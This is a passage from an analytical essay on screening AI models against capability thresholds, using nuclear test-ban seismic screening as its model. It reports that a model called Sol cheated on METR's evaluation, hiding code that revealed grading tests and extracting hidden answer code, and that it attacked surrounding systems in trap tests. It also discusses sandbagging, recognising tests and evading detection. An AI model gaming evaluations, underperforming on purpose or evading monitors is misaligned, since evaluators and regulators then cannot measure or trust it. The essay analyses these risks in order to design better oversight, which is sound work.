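The margin so far covers only the luck of which tasks were in the test. Results also depend on the instructions, the software tools and the time the model gets, and these affect all the tasks together. This is like the model error that Anderson and colleagues added to the magnitude comparison, which more stations could not reduce. Suppose that such choices typically shift the result by 5 percentage points. With 100 tasks, the margin becomes

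1.96 × √(0.03² + 0.05²) = 11.4 percentage points

The upper bound is then 21.4 per cent, so the rule no longer clears the model. With an unlimited number of tasks, the bound would be 19.8 per cent, just low enough to clear it. If the typical shift were 6 points instead of 5, the rule would not clear the model, however many tasks it was given.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

A real evaluation from June 2026 shows that this error can be much larger than 5 points. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time.

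Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column applies an invented limit of 100 hours:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Category |
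|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Screened out |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Not screened out |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Not screened out |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The interval in the first row doesn't reflect this spread because it was calculated with the scoring rule held fixed. METR considers none of the three figures robust. "Insufficient data" would therefore be a fair category, particularly because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the results for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

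Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring how well a model does honest work. For screening, it is dangerous because a model that cheats more scores lower and is more likely to be cleared. In a test of hacking ability, breaking into the marking system would itself be evidence of that ability.

METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion may well be right, but METR reached it through the kind of expert judgement that the test ban's negotiators left to states, rather than by applying an agreed rule.

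The evaluation also depended on OpenAI, which provided access to the model under a confidentiality agreement and had to approve METR's report. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any based on non-public information. A seismic station can record an explosion without the tester's permission, but nobody can measure a private model from outside in the same way, so states would need rights of access before a common threshold could work.

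### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

Earthquakes in 2026 are much like those in 1996, and a good measurement of one remains useful, but AI tests become less useful over time. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was also worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently.

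If every new model scores 100 per cent, a rule that only clears models that do badly will clear none of them. Saturation therefore makes the test useless, but is not dangerous in itself. The list for closer examination fills up, much as the SSEB has filled up with events that the program cannot test. Replacement test sets tend to be small, which makes models harder to clear. Under the invented rule, a model that solved two of 20 tasks would have an upper bound of 23 per cent and stay on the list.

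Leaked answers raise a model's score, which keeps it on the list. Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem because it lowers the score and could take the model off the list. A developer could train a model to fail dangerous tasks while doing well at everything else. Ordinary safety training has a similar effect. When testers tried to get around the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If testers counted refusals as failures, Astra would appear less capable of hacking than Sol. A common test would therefore have to use versions without these safeguards, as METR did with Sol.

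A model might also underperform without anyone intending it, if it recognised that it was being tested and that a high score would have consequences. METR observed that Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. However, METR described Sol cheating to raise its scores, which is not evidence that it held back. Pachocki still expects models to get better at recognising tests as their perplexity falls.

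A good result and a successful deception can look identical. OpenAI set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better training, and it may be. But METR had warned in June that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a model that solves 10 per cent of dangerous tasks may be weak, or it may be deliberately underperforming.

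Physics limits how much a state can muffle an explosion, but no comparable law limits how far a capable model can lower its own evaluation score.

### No known explosions to learn from

Seismologists had 409 known nuclear explosions from which to work out the present Ms:mb line. To place the invented 20 per cent limit in the same way, states would need scores from many models that were known to be capable of the harm in question. If those models solved 60 per cent of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the line would belong at

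60 − 1.96 × 20 = 21 per cent

But no such group of models exists. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has designated as Critical, and variation cannot be measured from one case. The designation also rests partly on test scores, so using it to decide what those scores mean would be circular. Without known cases, a limit of 20 per cent is a guess, and nobody can say how often it would clear a dangerous model.

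Real incidents might provide some cases. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Astra was not involved, so none of the models responsible had a Critical designation. OpenAI had not necessarily assessed them wrongly, because breaking into one platform is less than the definition of Critical requires. But the incident shows that a model can do real damage below the level at which a company applies its strictest rules.

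Researchers could also create test cases. They could train a model to be good at dangerous tasks, teach it to hide this, and see whether the screening test detected it. They could also compare how far people get on such tasks with and without a model's help. Either would be better than guessing, although a model trained to hide an ability may not behave like one that learned to hide it by itself. This is a little like calibrating the seismic network with chemical explosions, which are useful for the purpose even though the treaty bans only nuclear ones.

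### Would better testing be enough?

Testers can respond to underperformance most directly by trying harder to bring out what a model can do. They can use a version without safeguards, give it better tools and more attempts, read its reasoning and train it briefly on similar tasks. METR had access to Sol's unedited reasoning and to OpenAI's own guide for setting up the software around the model. A rule could also require testers to use the scoring method least likely to clear a model, so that Sol's cheating would have counted as success and kept it on the list. These measures reduce the risk of clearing a dangerous model, but testers would still learn only that it is at least as capable as its best result, and a better team might find more.

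Wider margins can allow for this, as Working Group B's stricter line did for unusual explosions, but only up to a point. The interval in METR's second calculation runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and no sensible threshold would lie above that. If margins that reflect the real uncertainty are usually that wide, the rule will clear only the weakest models. That may still be useful, since there are many of them.

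Frequent revision could keep the tests current. As under the CTBT, states could keep the thresholds in a manual that is easier to change than the treaty. They could also let each threshold expire after six months unless they renewed it. After a threshold expired, every model would be in the "insufficient data" category until states renewed it. That would prevent an old test from clearing new models. But if renewal required consensus, any state that disliked the system could stop it by blocking renewal.

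Using several measures is better than using one, but AI evaluators should not combine them as the IDC does. The IDC removes an event if it has one positive score, but a model that is weak at one kind of hacking may be strong at another, so it should have to pass every test. Suppose that each of three tests wrongly clears 10 per cent of dangerous models and that the errors are independent. If a model had to pass only one test, 27 per cent of dangerous models would get through, compared with 0.1 per cent if it had to pass all three. But a model that detects one test may also detect the others, and if the errors coincided completely, 10 per cent would get through under either rule.

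The best candidates for agreement are probably tests of necessary skills, which come closest to the logic of the depth criterion. A model that cannot attack a known flaw, even with good tools and many attempts, is unlikely to find and exploit unknown ones in well-protected systems. A very low score on a test like ExploitBench would then be a reason to screen a model out, while a perfect score would mean only that experts had to look further. This rule would neither have cleared Astra nor identified it as Critical.

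States could start with an equivalent of the Standard Event Bulletin (SEB) and leave the Standard Screened Event Bulletin (SSEB) for later. They would agree on how to report a result, including the number of tasks and attempts, the model version, the treatment of cheating and the margin of error. They would then publish results for every model above a certain size, without screening any out. This would fit the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described, and it would not require the United States or China to accept a limit on its own companies. It would also produce the record of scores needed to choose a sensible limit.
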